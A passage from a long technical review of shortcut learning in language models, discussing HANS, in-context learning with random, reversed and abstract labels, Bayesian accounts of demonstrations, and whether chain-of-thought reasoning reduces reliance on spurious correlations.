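| Leaked benchmark | The shortcut is stronger on published items than on similar new ones | Models pretrained with and without the benchmark |
| Instruction tuning | The shortcut appears or grows after tuning | One base model tuned on different datasets |

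**General text.** *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts from general text. Selecting texts for a dataset can create links between otherwise unrelated features, and a model trained on those texts will learn the links. McKenna and colleagues attribute both of their shortcuts to pretraining because LLaMA and PaLM showed them without any other training. That rules out instruction tuning as the only cause. The base version of GPT-3 also favors word overlap, which supports the same conclusion. But a base model may have seen benchmark data too, so testing one doesn't separate the effect of that data from the effect of general text. The surname experiments control the pretraining text and show that a regularity in it is enough to produce confident errors.

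**Leaked benchmarks.** Ghosh and colleagues suspected a leak when Qwen 2.5 7B did far better on MNLI than other models. But a high score alone can't show whether the model learned the task, the artifacts or the individual answers. When a model's training data is public, as with OLMo, researchers can search it for the benchmark. A leak can also hide a shortcut. A model that has seen HANS with its labels may do well on HANS and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

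**Instruction tuning.** Sun and colleagues blame instruction tuning, or the training on human feedback that often follows it, because tuned models had much larger drops on HANS than their base versions. However, most of those base models scored only 50 to 63 percent, and a model that can barely do the task will show little difference between the labels whether or not it has the shortcut. The strongest evidence for their view comes from T5-XXL, which scored 69.5 percent without demonstrations and had no drop. After instruction tuning, the same model (Flan-T5-XXL) scored 72.6 percent with a drop of 54.8 points. The tuning data, the Flan collection, covers many existing language datasets.

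Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, show that fine-tuning can teach a model to link a topic with a grammatical pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different pattern for each topic. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in the usual pattern and 40 percent in a pattern from another topic. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the expected answer 93 percent of the time.

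Their evidence from existing instruction data is weaker. They sorted prompt templates for tweets from the Flan collection by whether OLMo-2-7B answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. The model scored 85 percent with one group of templates and 48 percent with the other, but some difference was to be expected because of the sorting. Paraphrases that changed the grammar produced almost the same difference, 35 points instead of 37, which suggests that sentence structure was not the main cause.

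Swapping the tuning data is the most direct way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 biases known from human psychology. These included belief bias, which resembles attestation bias and means judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

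All these scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in more than their pretraining data, including their architecture and size. Tuning clearly affected how strong a bias was. On one measure of belief bias, both base models scored close to zero, while after their original tuning T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning data, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. So pretraining may leave a tendency that becomes visible only after tuning. If so, finding no bias in a base model would not rule out pretraining as the source. These were general biases in judgment, though, and a shortcut such as word overlap might behave differently.

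### What pretraining contributes to robustness

Pretraining can also help models avoid shortcuts. RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on more data than BERT, did much better on HANS, though we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from the extra data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reported RoBERTa-large's result in 2020. Sun and colleagues cite it among the works behind a broad agreement that larger models, more balanced data and better training methods reduce shortcut learning.

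Warstadt et al. and Liu et al. provide better evidence, because both compared models with different amounts of pretraining data and found that more data helped. Some inherited shortcuts also seem to matter less in stronger models. When attestation bias pointed to the wrong answer on RTE, GPT-3.5 lost 37.1 points and PaLM lost 3.7.

So pretraining can teach a model a shortcut and also help it learn from examples that contradict the shortcut. A prompted model benefits from that help only if its prompt contains such examples, and a short prompt of randomly chosen examples often won't.

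## How earlier preferences and the prompt's evidence combine

Demonstrations that contradict a shortcut can turn a model away from it, but a model that favored the shortcut more strongly beforehand should need more of them. To explain how this earlier preference combines with the prompt's evidence, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model infers what kind of text a prompt is, as it would for any document, and continues it accordingly.

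Online biographies, for example, often give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept, and a model that has learned it can better predict how a biography continues. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer that the examples go from name to nationality and answer "Polish". In symbols,

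p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts the model learned in pretraining. By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to the concept's probability before the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

Xie and colleagues prove that, for a simplified artificial language, this inference reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows without limit. Sixteen examples are far from that limit. The proof also assumes that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's rule is one of the concepts in that distribution. Each example must carry enough information about the rule to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in ordinary documents.

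### How many counterexamples a Bayesian learner needs

With only two candidate rules, the theory reduces to

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how strongly the learner favors one rule over the other before seeing the examples. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples' labels under that rule, divided by their probability under the other.

Suppose a learner's prior odds are 12 to 1 that labels follow sentiment rather than topic, and its assumed label error rate is 10 percent. The odds are roughly the ratio in which text-davinci-002 followed the two features. The label 1 on a positive film review has a probability of 0.9 under both rules, so that example doesn't change the odds. If a positive restaurant review is labeled 0, the label has a probability of 0.9 under the topic rule but 0.1 under the sentiment rule, which multiplies the odds for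 topic by 9.

| Examples that contradict sentiment | Odds, sentiment to topic | Probability of topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 42.9% |
| 2 | 1 to 6.75 | 87.1% |
| 8 | 1 to 3.6 million | nearly 100% |

Two such examples should therefore reverse the preference. In tests by Si and colleagues, however, eight contradicting demonstrations out of sixteen raised text-davinci-002's agreement with the other rule by only about 21 points on average. The model switched almost completely to topic but hardly at all to punctuation.

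### Why eight counterexamples can fail

The real prior odds may be much longer than 12 to 1. A model that always gives the more probable label would sort every review by sentiment whether the odds were 12 to 1 or a million to one, so we can't infer the odds from the share of reviews it sorts that way. But if each example shifts the odds by a factor of 9, eight examples would overturn any prior odds below 43 million to one.

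Perhaps the model expects many more wrong labels. For eight contradicting examples to leave odds of 12 to 1 exactly balanced, however, it would have to expect 42 percent of labels to be wrong. A learner could also infer the error rate from the prompt. Suppose it starts out considering every error rate e from 0 to 1 equally likely. Topic fits all sixteen labels and sentiment fits only eight, so the likelihood ratio in favor of topic is

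∫ (1 − e)¹⁶ de / ∫ e⁸ (1 − e)⁸ de = 12,870

This is still far more than the learner needs to abandon a preference of 12 to 1.

Another possibility is that examples add up more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log odds of a target behavior after N examples of it as

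log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the first example, and α discounts later ones. With α = 0, every example counts equally. They fitted the formula mainly to prompts that gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers typical of some personality, and it predicted the model's behavior well in settings left out of the fit. They found a similar pattern for sentiment labels with rearranged meanings.

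The discount alone can't explain the GPT-3 result. If the first example multiplies the odds by 9, it nearly cancels a 12 to 1 preference by itself, however heavily later examples are discounted. But if the first example multiplies the odds by only 1.35, reversing the preference takes nine examples with no discount and about 69 with α = 0.5. The formula also doesn't explain why an example would shift the odds so little.

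The most plausible explanation for the cases where the model's earlier preference persisted despite the examples is that a rule as unfamiliar as sorting reviews by their last character had almost no prior probability. If a model can't reliably detect a feature such as word overlap, labels that depend on that feature will also look like noise.

Language models may not follow Bayes' rule at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. The property requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of its predictions after each possible next example, weighted by how likely the learner considers that example. Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations also seems to be evidence that the models don't follow Bayes' rule. But this sensitivity doesn't refute Xie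 and colleagues' theory, because small models they trained on artificial data that fit the theory were sensitive to order too. The formula is most useful as a standard for how much a set of examples should change a model's answers.

### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that giving a model demonstrations with random labels often does little harm to its performance. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. With sixteen demonstrations, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. If the models had learned the tasks from their demonstrations, random labels should have ruined their performance.

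Even demonstrations with only wrong labels usually helped. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97 percent of the improvement it got from correct demonstrations. On classification, wrong labels lowered its score by nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the labels. The demonstrations thus showed the models what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible, even when the pairings were wrong. This fits with what Xie and colleagues also found, that the inputs themselves carry information about the task.

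Some of the small losses in accuracy mean little, because several models did hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels. Where a model could do the task, a small loss implies either strong prior preferences or weak evidence from each example. A learner that favored the usual label meanings over reversed ones by 12 to 1, with each example again counting for a factor of 9, would lose much more accuracy than Min and colleagues observed. In a two-label task, wrong labels outnumber correct ones in 40 percent of randomly labeled sixteen-example prompts, and the learner would switch to the reversed meanings in each of those.

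A model that makes little use of how inputs and labels are paired in the prompt can't learn a shortcut from those pairings, but correct pairings also can't remove a shortcut it already has. Random labels are a special case because they fit no simple rule and so do little to shift a model from its usual rule. A planted trigger that always appears with the same label does provide a simple rule, which models often follow.

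Newer work supports the original finding but shows its limits. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored about 89.5 percent on SST-2 whether the labels in its selected demonstrations were correct, random or generated by a model. But *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 12 percent or less in six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters when every demonstration had the same label. Unlike random labels, identical labels fit the very simple rule of always giving that answer.

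*In-Context Fixation* also used nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", and the models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on these words. The paper argues that a Bayesian learner should instead treat such a mixture as uninformative, but this claim seems too strong. Nonsense labels don't show which input gets which label, but they are good evidence that the next label will be nonsense too.

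### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain the effect of random labels by separating two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, then relying on what pretraining taught about it. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on sixteen classification datasets in three conditions:

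- **Correct labels**, which allow both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels**, which leave only recognition.
- **Abstract labels**, such as numbers, letters or symbols, in a prompt that doesn't describe the task. Pan and colleagues assigned these at random for every test item, because even "0" turned out to lean toward "negative".

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew or received more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but large models improved steadily with more demonstrations. With sixteen demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct labels.

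This may be why Min and colleagues saw such small losses. Most of their experiments gave sixteen demonstrations to models of at most 13 billion parameters, which relied mainly on recognition. Pan and colleagues found that random labels hurt performance more in larger models. They also found that performance with abstract labels improved less on natural language inference than on sentiment, which suggests that models depend more on their earlier preferences when a task is hard.

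Learning an abstract label is a modest kind of learning. A model that can already recognize sentiment, for example, only has to work out that "@" stands for praise and "#" for complaint. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of task recognition. Their test shows that larger models can attach new labels to a familiar feature, but it does not show that they can adopt an unfamiliar feature.

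Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models do worse at in-context learning when the competition is stronger. How much a model relies on its prompt may therefore depend on when its pretraining stopped as well as on its size.

### Reversed labels

Reversing the labels in a prompt makes its evidence conflict with the model's earlier preferences. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a model that follows the demonstrations should reverse its answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six tasks with sixteen demonstrations per label. They scored the answers by the labels' usual meanings, so accuracy well below 50 percent shows that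 a model has followed the reversal.

Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent when all the labels in the prompt were reversed. Reversing every one of its usual answers would have brought it to 9.7 percent. The largest base GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, and smaller models barely changed. A PaLM model fell to 31 percent. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at overriding what they learned in pretraining, even though they may have stronger preferences to override.

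Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance with reversed labels. Some instruction-tuned models can still follow a reversal, since text-davinci-002 is instruction-tuned and followed it best of all. Wei and colleagues did not compare text-davinci-002 with the base GPT-3 because the two may differ in more than instruction tuning.

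Text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers when given reversed labels, but it kept sorting reviews by sentiment when eight demonstrations favored punctuation. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, since the reversal prompts had 32 demonstrations and all of them contradicted the usual labels. But a model given reversed labels still sorts by sentiment and only has to swap the answers, whereas the punctuation rule requires it to ignore sentiment. Success with reversed labels is therefore weak evidence that a model can escape a shortcut, which requires dropping one feature for another.

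Model size may matter less than the 2023 results suggested. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels on tasks about a given text, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Krishna Kumar reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year, partly because of how that paper measures success. Its main score counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so every model scored zero.

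In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the true label on 47.4 percent of SST-2 reviews and the reversed label on 52.6 percent when given eight reversed demonstrations. With eight correct demonstrations, it got 92.5 percent right. The reversed examples had therefore canceled the model's preference without replacing it. On sentiment tasks, a single reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so more examples might have completed the switch. The prompt also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, which was evidence for the labels' usual meanings.

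Fine-tuning can still be the more effective way to overcome such a preference. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained demonstrations worked best. A limited search found no repeat of Wei and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

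### Generalizing from weights and from context

The effects of pretraining and the prompt are hard to separate in a large language model, but researchers can control both by training small models from scratch. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) did this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* to compare how models generalize from each source.

In their test, each item has two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. The model learns that AX and AW belong to one category and BW to another, then has to classify BX. The first feature alone explains all three examples, so a model that uses a simple rule will put BX with BW. BX is equally similar to AX and BW, so a model that compares whole items will choose each category half the time. X resembles a spurious feature because it has appeared with only one category but isn't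 needed to explain the labels.

When the small models learned the examples through training, they always followed the simple rule. When they had the examples only in context, they compared whole items and split their answers evenly. Their pretraining for in-context learning had favored neither strategy. In this experiment, the models were more sensitive to the irrelevant feature when they learned from context than when they learned through their weights, which is the opposite of what the argument from few examples predicts.

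Chan and colleagues gave language models descriptions of colored shapes with nonsense names. A model with 70 billion parameters gave in-context answers that were partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion parameters mostly compared whole items. Small models also learned to follow rules in context after training on sequences that required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns, which larger models learn and apply to their prompts.

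Following a simple rule isn't always safer. In the BX test, only one feature explains all the examples, so a rule-based learner finds it. If two features fit equally well, the rule-based learner may settle on the spurious one and follow it consistently, whereas a learner that compares whole items will be influenced by both.

The variety of the training data also matters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), small models learned to predict sequences from random processes. When trained on few processes, the models memorized them and used the context only to identify which one they were seeing. When trained on many, they estimated the pattern from the context, so they could handle new processes. With an intermediate number, some models first learned to generalize, then lost the ability as they memorized the training processes.

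### Training a model to ignore a spurious feature

If training determines how a model uses its context, the right training might teach it to resist spurious correlations there. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues tried this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024), using a network with 80 million parameters. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds, mostly against water, and landbirds, mostly against land. An existing vision model turned each picture into a list of 768 numbers, so the network only had to learn how to classify these lists from labeled examples.

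Ordinary training used sequences of up to 512 labeled pictures, and the network had to predict each label from the pictures and labels before it. This caused two problems. The relationship between pictures and labels was the same in every sequence, so the network could store it in its weights and ignore the examples. The link between birds and backgrounds also held throughout the training data, so nothing discouraged the network from using it.

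Harutyunyan and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. After ordinary training, it was 87.0 percent with four examples in the context and 84.8 percent with 512. Because the additional examples did not raise accuracy, the network was evidently classifying birds using what it had learned in training.

Their new procedure works as follows:

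1. **Shuffle the inputs.** For each sequence, choose a random order for the 768 numbers and apply it to every picture in that sequence. The network can no longer store one fixed rule in its weights and has to work out the rule from the examples.
2. **Separate examples from questions.** Draw the labeled examples so that background usually predicts the bird, with 10 percent exceptions in each class. Draw the pictures to be classified equally from all four combinations, so that background is useless for them.
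3. **Ask a question after every example.** Place an unlabeled picture after each labeled one and have the network predict its label. Block the rest of the sequence from using these question pictures, and number the positions as though they weren't there.
4. **Train only on the questions.** Compute the loss from the predictions for the question pictures, so that the network is never rewarded for using background to predict the labels of the examples.

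The third step makes training efficient because one pass through the sequence trains the model with every number of examples from 1 to 512. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, with 512 examples. For the middle column, Harutyunyan and colleagues added a strong background signal to the numbers representing each picture. CelebA is a set of portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is the person's sex.

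| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, stronger background | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, shuffled inputs | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 |
| Balanced questions | 86.9 | 82.1 | 27.5 |
| Balanced questions, shuffled inputs | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 |

On the original Waterbirds, shuffling alone was enough, because the vision model already represented birds much more clearly than backgrounds. On the other two datasets, the network needed both changes. With the stronger background, the full procedure beat a conventional classifier trained on the same 512 examples (75.7 percent) and GroupDRO, a standard method that minimizes the loss on the worst group (86.9 percent). The procedure also made the network rely less on negation words in MNLI.

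However, the network had apparently learned to ignore one particular background feature, not to detect spurious features in general. It could separate pairs of bird species with 99.7 percent accuracy from 100 examples in tasks without a spurious feature. But when Harutyunyan and colleagues had the network trained on the original Waterbirds classify backgrounds, with the birds as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 9.3 percent. When they tested it with the stronger background signal, it got every picture with the usual background right and every picture with an unusual one wrong.

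Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained networks on many tasks, each with a different pair of animal or plant categories. To create spurious features, they overwrote some of the numbers in 10 percent of each category's examples with numbers from the other category. They also told the network which examples were exceptions and sometimes repeated an earlier example as a question. On categories absent from training, the best version got 99.1 percent of the exceptions right, about the same as GroupDRO. With 256 examples from Waterbirds, which it had never seen, it reached 92.2 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.8 percent for GroupDRO. With the stronger background, it reached only 2.3 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for GroupDRO.

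In the Bayesian account, the procedure changes the network's prior. When the background never helps with the training questions, the network learns to give little weight to rules about background, even when they fit most of the examples in the context. More varied training extends this learned preference to new tasks, but only if their spurious features resemble those from training.

Nobody designed the pretraining text of large language models for this purpose. When a web page lists labeled items, the next item usually comes from the same source, so a spurious link among the earlier items will probably hold for it too. Training to predict the next word then rewards a model for using the link, much as ordinary training did in these experiments. The great variety of tasks in pretraining should keep a large model from ignoring its context, but variety alone doesn't teach the model to distrust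 a pattern that fits every example.

The comparison has limits, because these networks were small, took lists of numbers as input instead of text, and had no information about what people usually want from a task. A large model's preference for sentiment over punctuation protects it from some spurious features without special training. For features it does not already ignore, developers could fine-tune it on prompts in which a pattern holds in the demonstrations but fails for the final question. They would need to know the spurious features in their training prompts, or insert them as Harutyunyan and colleagues did. Those features would also have to be varied enough to resemble the ones that occur by accident in users' prompts.

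## Does written reasoning remove a shortcut?

Harutyunyan and colleagues had to train networks specially to ignore spurious features. Having a model reason in writing before it answers, which is called chain of thought, is much easier. Users can ask for the steps or include worked steps in the demonstrations, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 write long chains of thought by default. A model that works out who paid whom might conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

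Two studies tested this on HANS and reached opposite conclusions. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) report in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* that chain of thought made models more likely to use the overlap rule. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that it notably reduced reliance on shortcuts.

### Turning statements into questions

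Mueller and colleagues first had the model turn statements into questions. For example, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes a question beginning "Have the yaks". Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and two rules fitted all of them. The syntactic rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the positional rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

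The rules differ on "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The syntactic rule gives a correct question beginning "Haven't my zebras", while the positional rule gives an ungrammatical one beginning "Have my zebras". Mueller and colleagues tested each model on 100 sentences where the rules agree and 100 where they differ, and checked whether the first word of the question was right. In a second task, models changed verbs from past to present tense and could make a verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun.

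Eight of the ten models learned the tasks, judging by the sentences where the rules agree. Accuracy varied widely on sentences where the rules disagree, and size did not explain the differences. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. Code-davinci-002, which was trained on a large amount of code, beat every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model. Mueller and colleagues conclude that code in the pretraining data mattered more than size, perhaps because code is full of nested structures.

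The cleanest comparison is between the two Llama models, because CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. But the CodeLlama version tested was also instruction-tuned, so the code training may not account for all of the improvement. Pretraining on code gave no consistent advantage on HANS.

Most errors in forming questions came from a third rule, which moves whichever auxiliary is not negated. Half of the verbs in the demonstrations were negated, so the models can't have learned this rule from the prompt. The preference comes from pretraining, possibly because questions more often begin with "has" than with "hasn't". Mueller and colleagues also point out that much smaller models score close to 100 percent on the same tasks after fine-tuning. That counts against the claim that learning from a few examples resists spurious correlations, although the models differed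 as well as the method.

Mueller and colleagues added written reasoning to the demonstrations, either describing the parts of the sentence in words or assigning them to variables in Python code. For questions, reasoning tended to raise accuracy on sentences where both rules work but not on those where the rules differ, although GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 seemed to benefit from the code version. For tenses, the verbal version lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence, while the code version lowered it only where the rules differ. A developer who tested only sentences where both rules work could therefore think that reasoning had helped, even if it had not improved accuracy where the rules differ.

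### Hand-written reasoning on HANS

The HANS prompts had eight MNLI demonstrations and asked whether the second sentence was "definitely true". Each of the three versions of the overlap rule had 100 test items per label. The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over the three versions. "Direct" means that the model answered without reasoning.

| Model | Entailment, direct | Entailment, reasoning | Non-entailment, direct | Non-entailment, reasoning |
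|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 97 | 81 | 59 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 97 | 91 | 57 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 100 | 70 | 48 |
| PaLM | 98 | 99 | 60 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 100 | 39 | 46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 | 98 | 68 | 51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

With written reasoning, most of the models answered "yes" more often, which raised accuracy where the overlap rule is right and lowered it where the rule is wrong. Text-davinci-001, an older GPT-3 model, was the most extreme. It answered "yes" to almost everything, scoring 99 percent on entailment and 2 percent on non-entailment. With only 300 items, GPT-4's drop of 6 points could be due to chance, but code-davinci-002's drop of 22 points is too large for that.

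GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below 10 percent on both labels with reasoning. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so the model probably often failed to give a readable answer, and its result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

The content of the reasoning may explain much of the harm. The demonstrations named the subject, verb and object of each sentence and then gave the answer. Comparing these roles can reveal when they have been swapped, as with the doctor and the actor. But in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the artist is the subject of "slept" in both premise and hypothesis. Comparing roles therefore makes the hypothesis look entailed, even though the "if" leaves open whether the artist slept.

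The results for the three versions of the rule fit this explanation. On the non-entailment items, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent for lexical overlap but from 88 to 38 percent for constituents, the group that includes the sleeping artist. Code-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 99 to 94 percent for lexical overlap and from 74 to 35 percent for constituents. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models a procedure that works only some of the time.

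### The Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues built a larger collection of tests, the Shortcut Suite. It has 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 HANS items for each version of the overlap rule, and three altered copies of the MNLI pairs:

- **Negation:** the hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red".
- **Position:** phrases such as "red is red" appear repeatedly at the beginning or end of a sentence.
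- **Style:** a program rewrites the premise in the language of the Bible.

They tested eight models with and without demonstrations, and with and without reasoning. The demonstrations were three random MNLI pairs. For reasoning without demonstrations, the prompt just asked the model to think step by step. For reasoning with demonstrations, GPT-4 wrote an analysis of each pair.

The next table shows the few-shot results on HANS, again averaged over the three versions of the rule.

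| Model | Entailment, direct | Entailment, reasoning | Non-entailment, direct | Non-entailment, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 87.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.8 | 86.2 | 23.8 | 50.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 95.0 | 85.0 | 53.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 58.6 | 70.9 | 56.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 92.4 | 65.7 | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 99.8 | 75.0 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
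| ChatGLM3 6B | 100.0 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.6 | 84.7 | 63.5 | 43.0 |

Reasoning greatly improved some of the non-entailment scores, but half of the models got worse. Without demonstrations, it raised these scores for six of the eight models. The gain was 41 points for Llama 2 Chat 13B and at most about 5 points for the other five.

The negation test gives better support for Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. A model that reasons through a sentence step by step can set aside an irrelevant remark about colors. With demonstrations, reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on the test from 49.7 to 67.3 percent, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed (83.9 and 83.0 percent). Gemini Pro rose from 45.6 to 63.2 percent even though it did worse on MNLI. Most of the other models also improved on negation.

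Yuan and colleagues also found that few-shot prompts generally did worse than zero-shot ones. On the non-entailment items of HANS, five of the eight models scored lower with few-shot prompts when they answered directly. Llama 2 Chat 70B dropped from 43.1 to 2.8 percent. It scored 57.8 percent on MNLI, so it wasn't answering "entailment" every time, which would have scored about 33 percent. ChatGLM3 6B scored 35.6 percent on MNLI, so a general preference for one label could explain its HANS result.

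Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models picked up biases from the examples. But since so few MNLI pairs are relevant to the strict overlap rule, Llama 2 Chat 70B more likely had the shortcut already, and the demonstrations made it follow the shortcut more.

Better-chosen demonstrations mostly solved the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on the non-entailment items was 60.8 percent with no demonstrations, 23.8 with MNLI demonstrations, and 60.5 with demonstrations from the shortcut datasets. Demonstrations from the shortcut datasets did better than no demonstrations on all the shortcut tests except the non-entailment items in two versions of HANS, where they were 2 and 5 points behind. Yuan and colleagues write that these demonstrations were still worse than none, but their own figures contradict that.

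### Why the two studies disagree

The models' scores without reasoning explain much of the disagreement. In Yuan and colleagues' few-shot tests, reasoning helped all four models that started below 50 percent on non-entailment and hurt all four that started above it. Most of Mueller and colleagues' models started above 50 percent, and all of those except CodeLlama got worse. Llama 2 70B appears in both studies, although Mueller and colleagues used the base model and Yuan and colleagues the chat version. Reasoning lowered its score from 68 to 51 percent in one study and raised it from 3 to 53 percent in the other.

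Non-entailment scores alone can also be misleading, because a model can raise them just by predicting "entailment" less often. Llama 2 Chat 13B gained 16 points on non-entailment but lost 27 on entailment, and its overall accuracy fell from 58 to 53 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did improve overall, from 59 to 69 percent.

Yuan and colleagues' results for Llama 3 without demonstrations show the same difference. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 21 points on non-entailment but lowered it by 25 points on entailment. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 27 points and lost 19, so only the larger model got better at telling the two labels apart.

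The answer format also differed. Mueller and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no", while Yuan and colleagues offered "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" and counted the last two as non-entailment. A model that tends to answer "neutral" will score well on non-entailment whether or not it interprets the sentence correctly. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had this tendency on ordinary MNLI pairs.

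GPT-4's few-shot non-entailment score fell slightly with written reasoning in both studies, from 64 to 58 percent in one and from 87.5 to 84.7 percent in the other. The scores differed between the studies by more than 20 points, much more than either drop, so the questions, labels and demonstrations seem to have mattered more for GPT-4 than whether it reasoned.

Neither conclusion holds for chain of thought in general. Reasoning helped models that had relied almost entirely on the overlap rule, and it helped models handle irrelevant additions to a sentence. But it often worsened the performance of models that already resisted the rule, especially when the demonstrations taught them to check the wrong thing.

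### Reasoning models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had the long training in reasoning that became common later. There seem to be no published HANS results split by label for reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is CenterBench, from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025). It is built from nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed."

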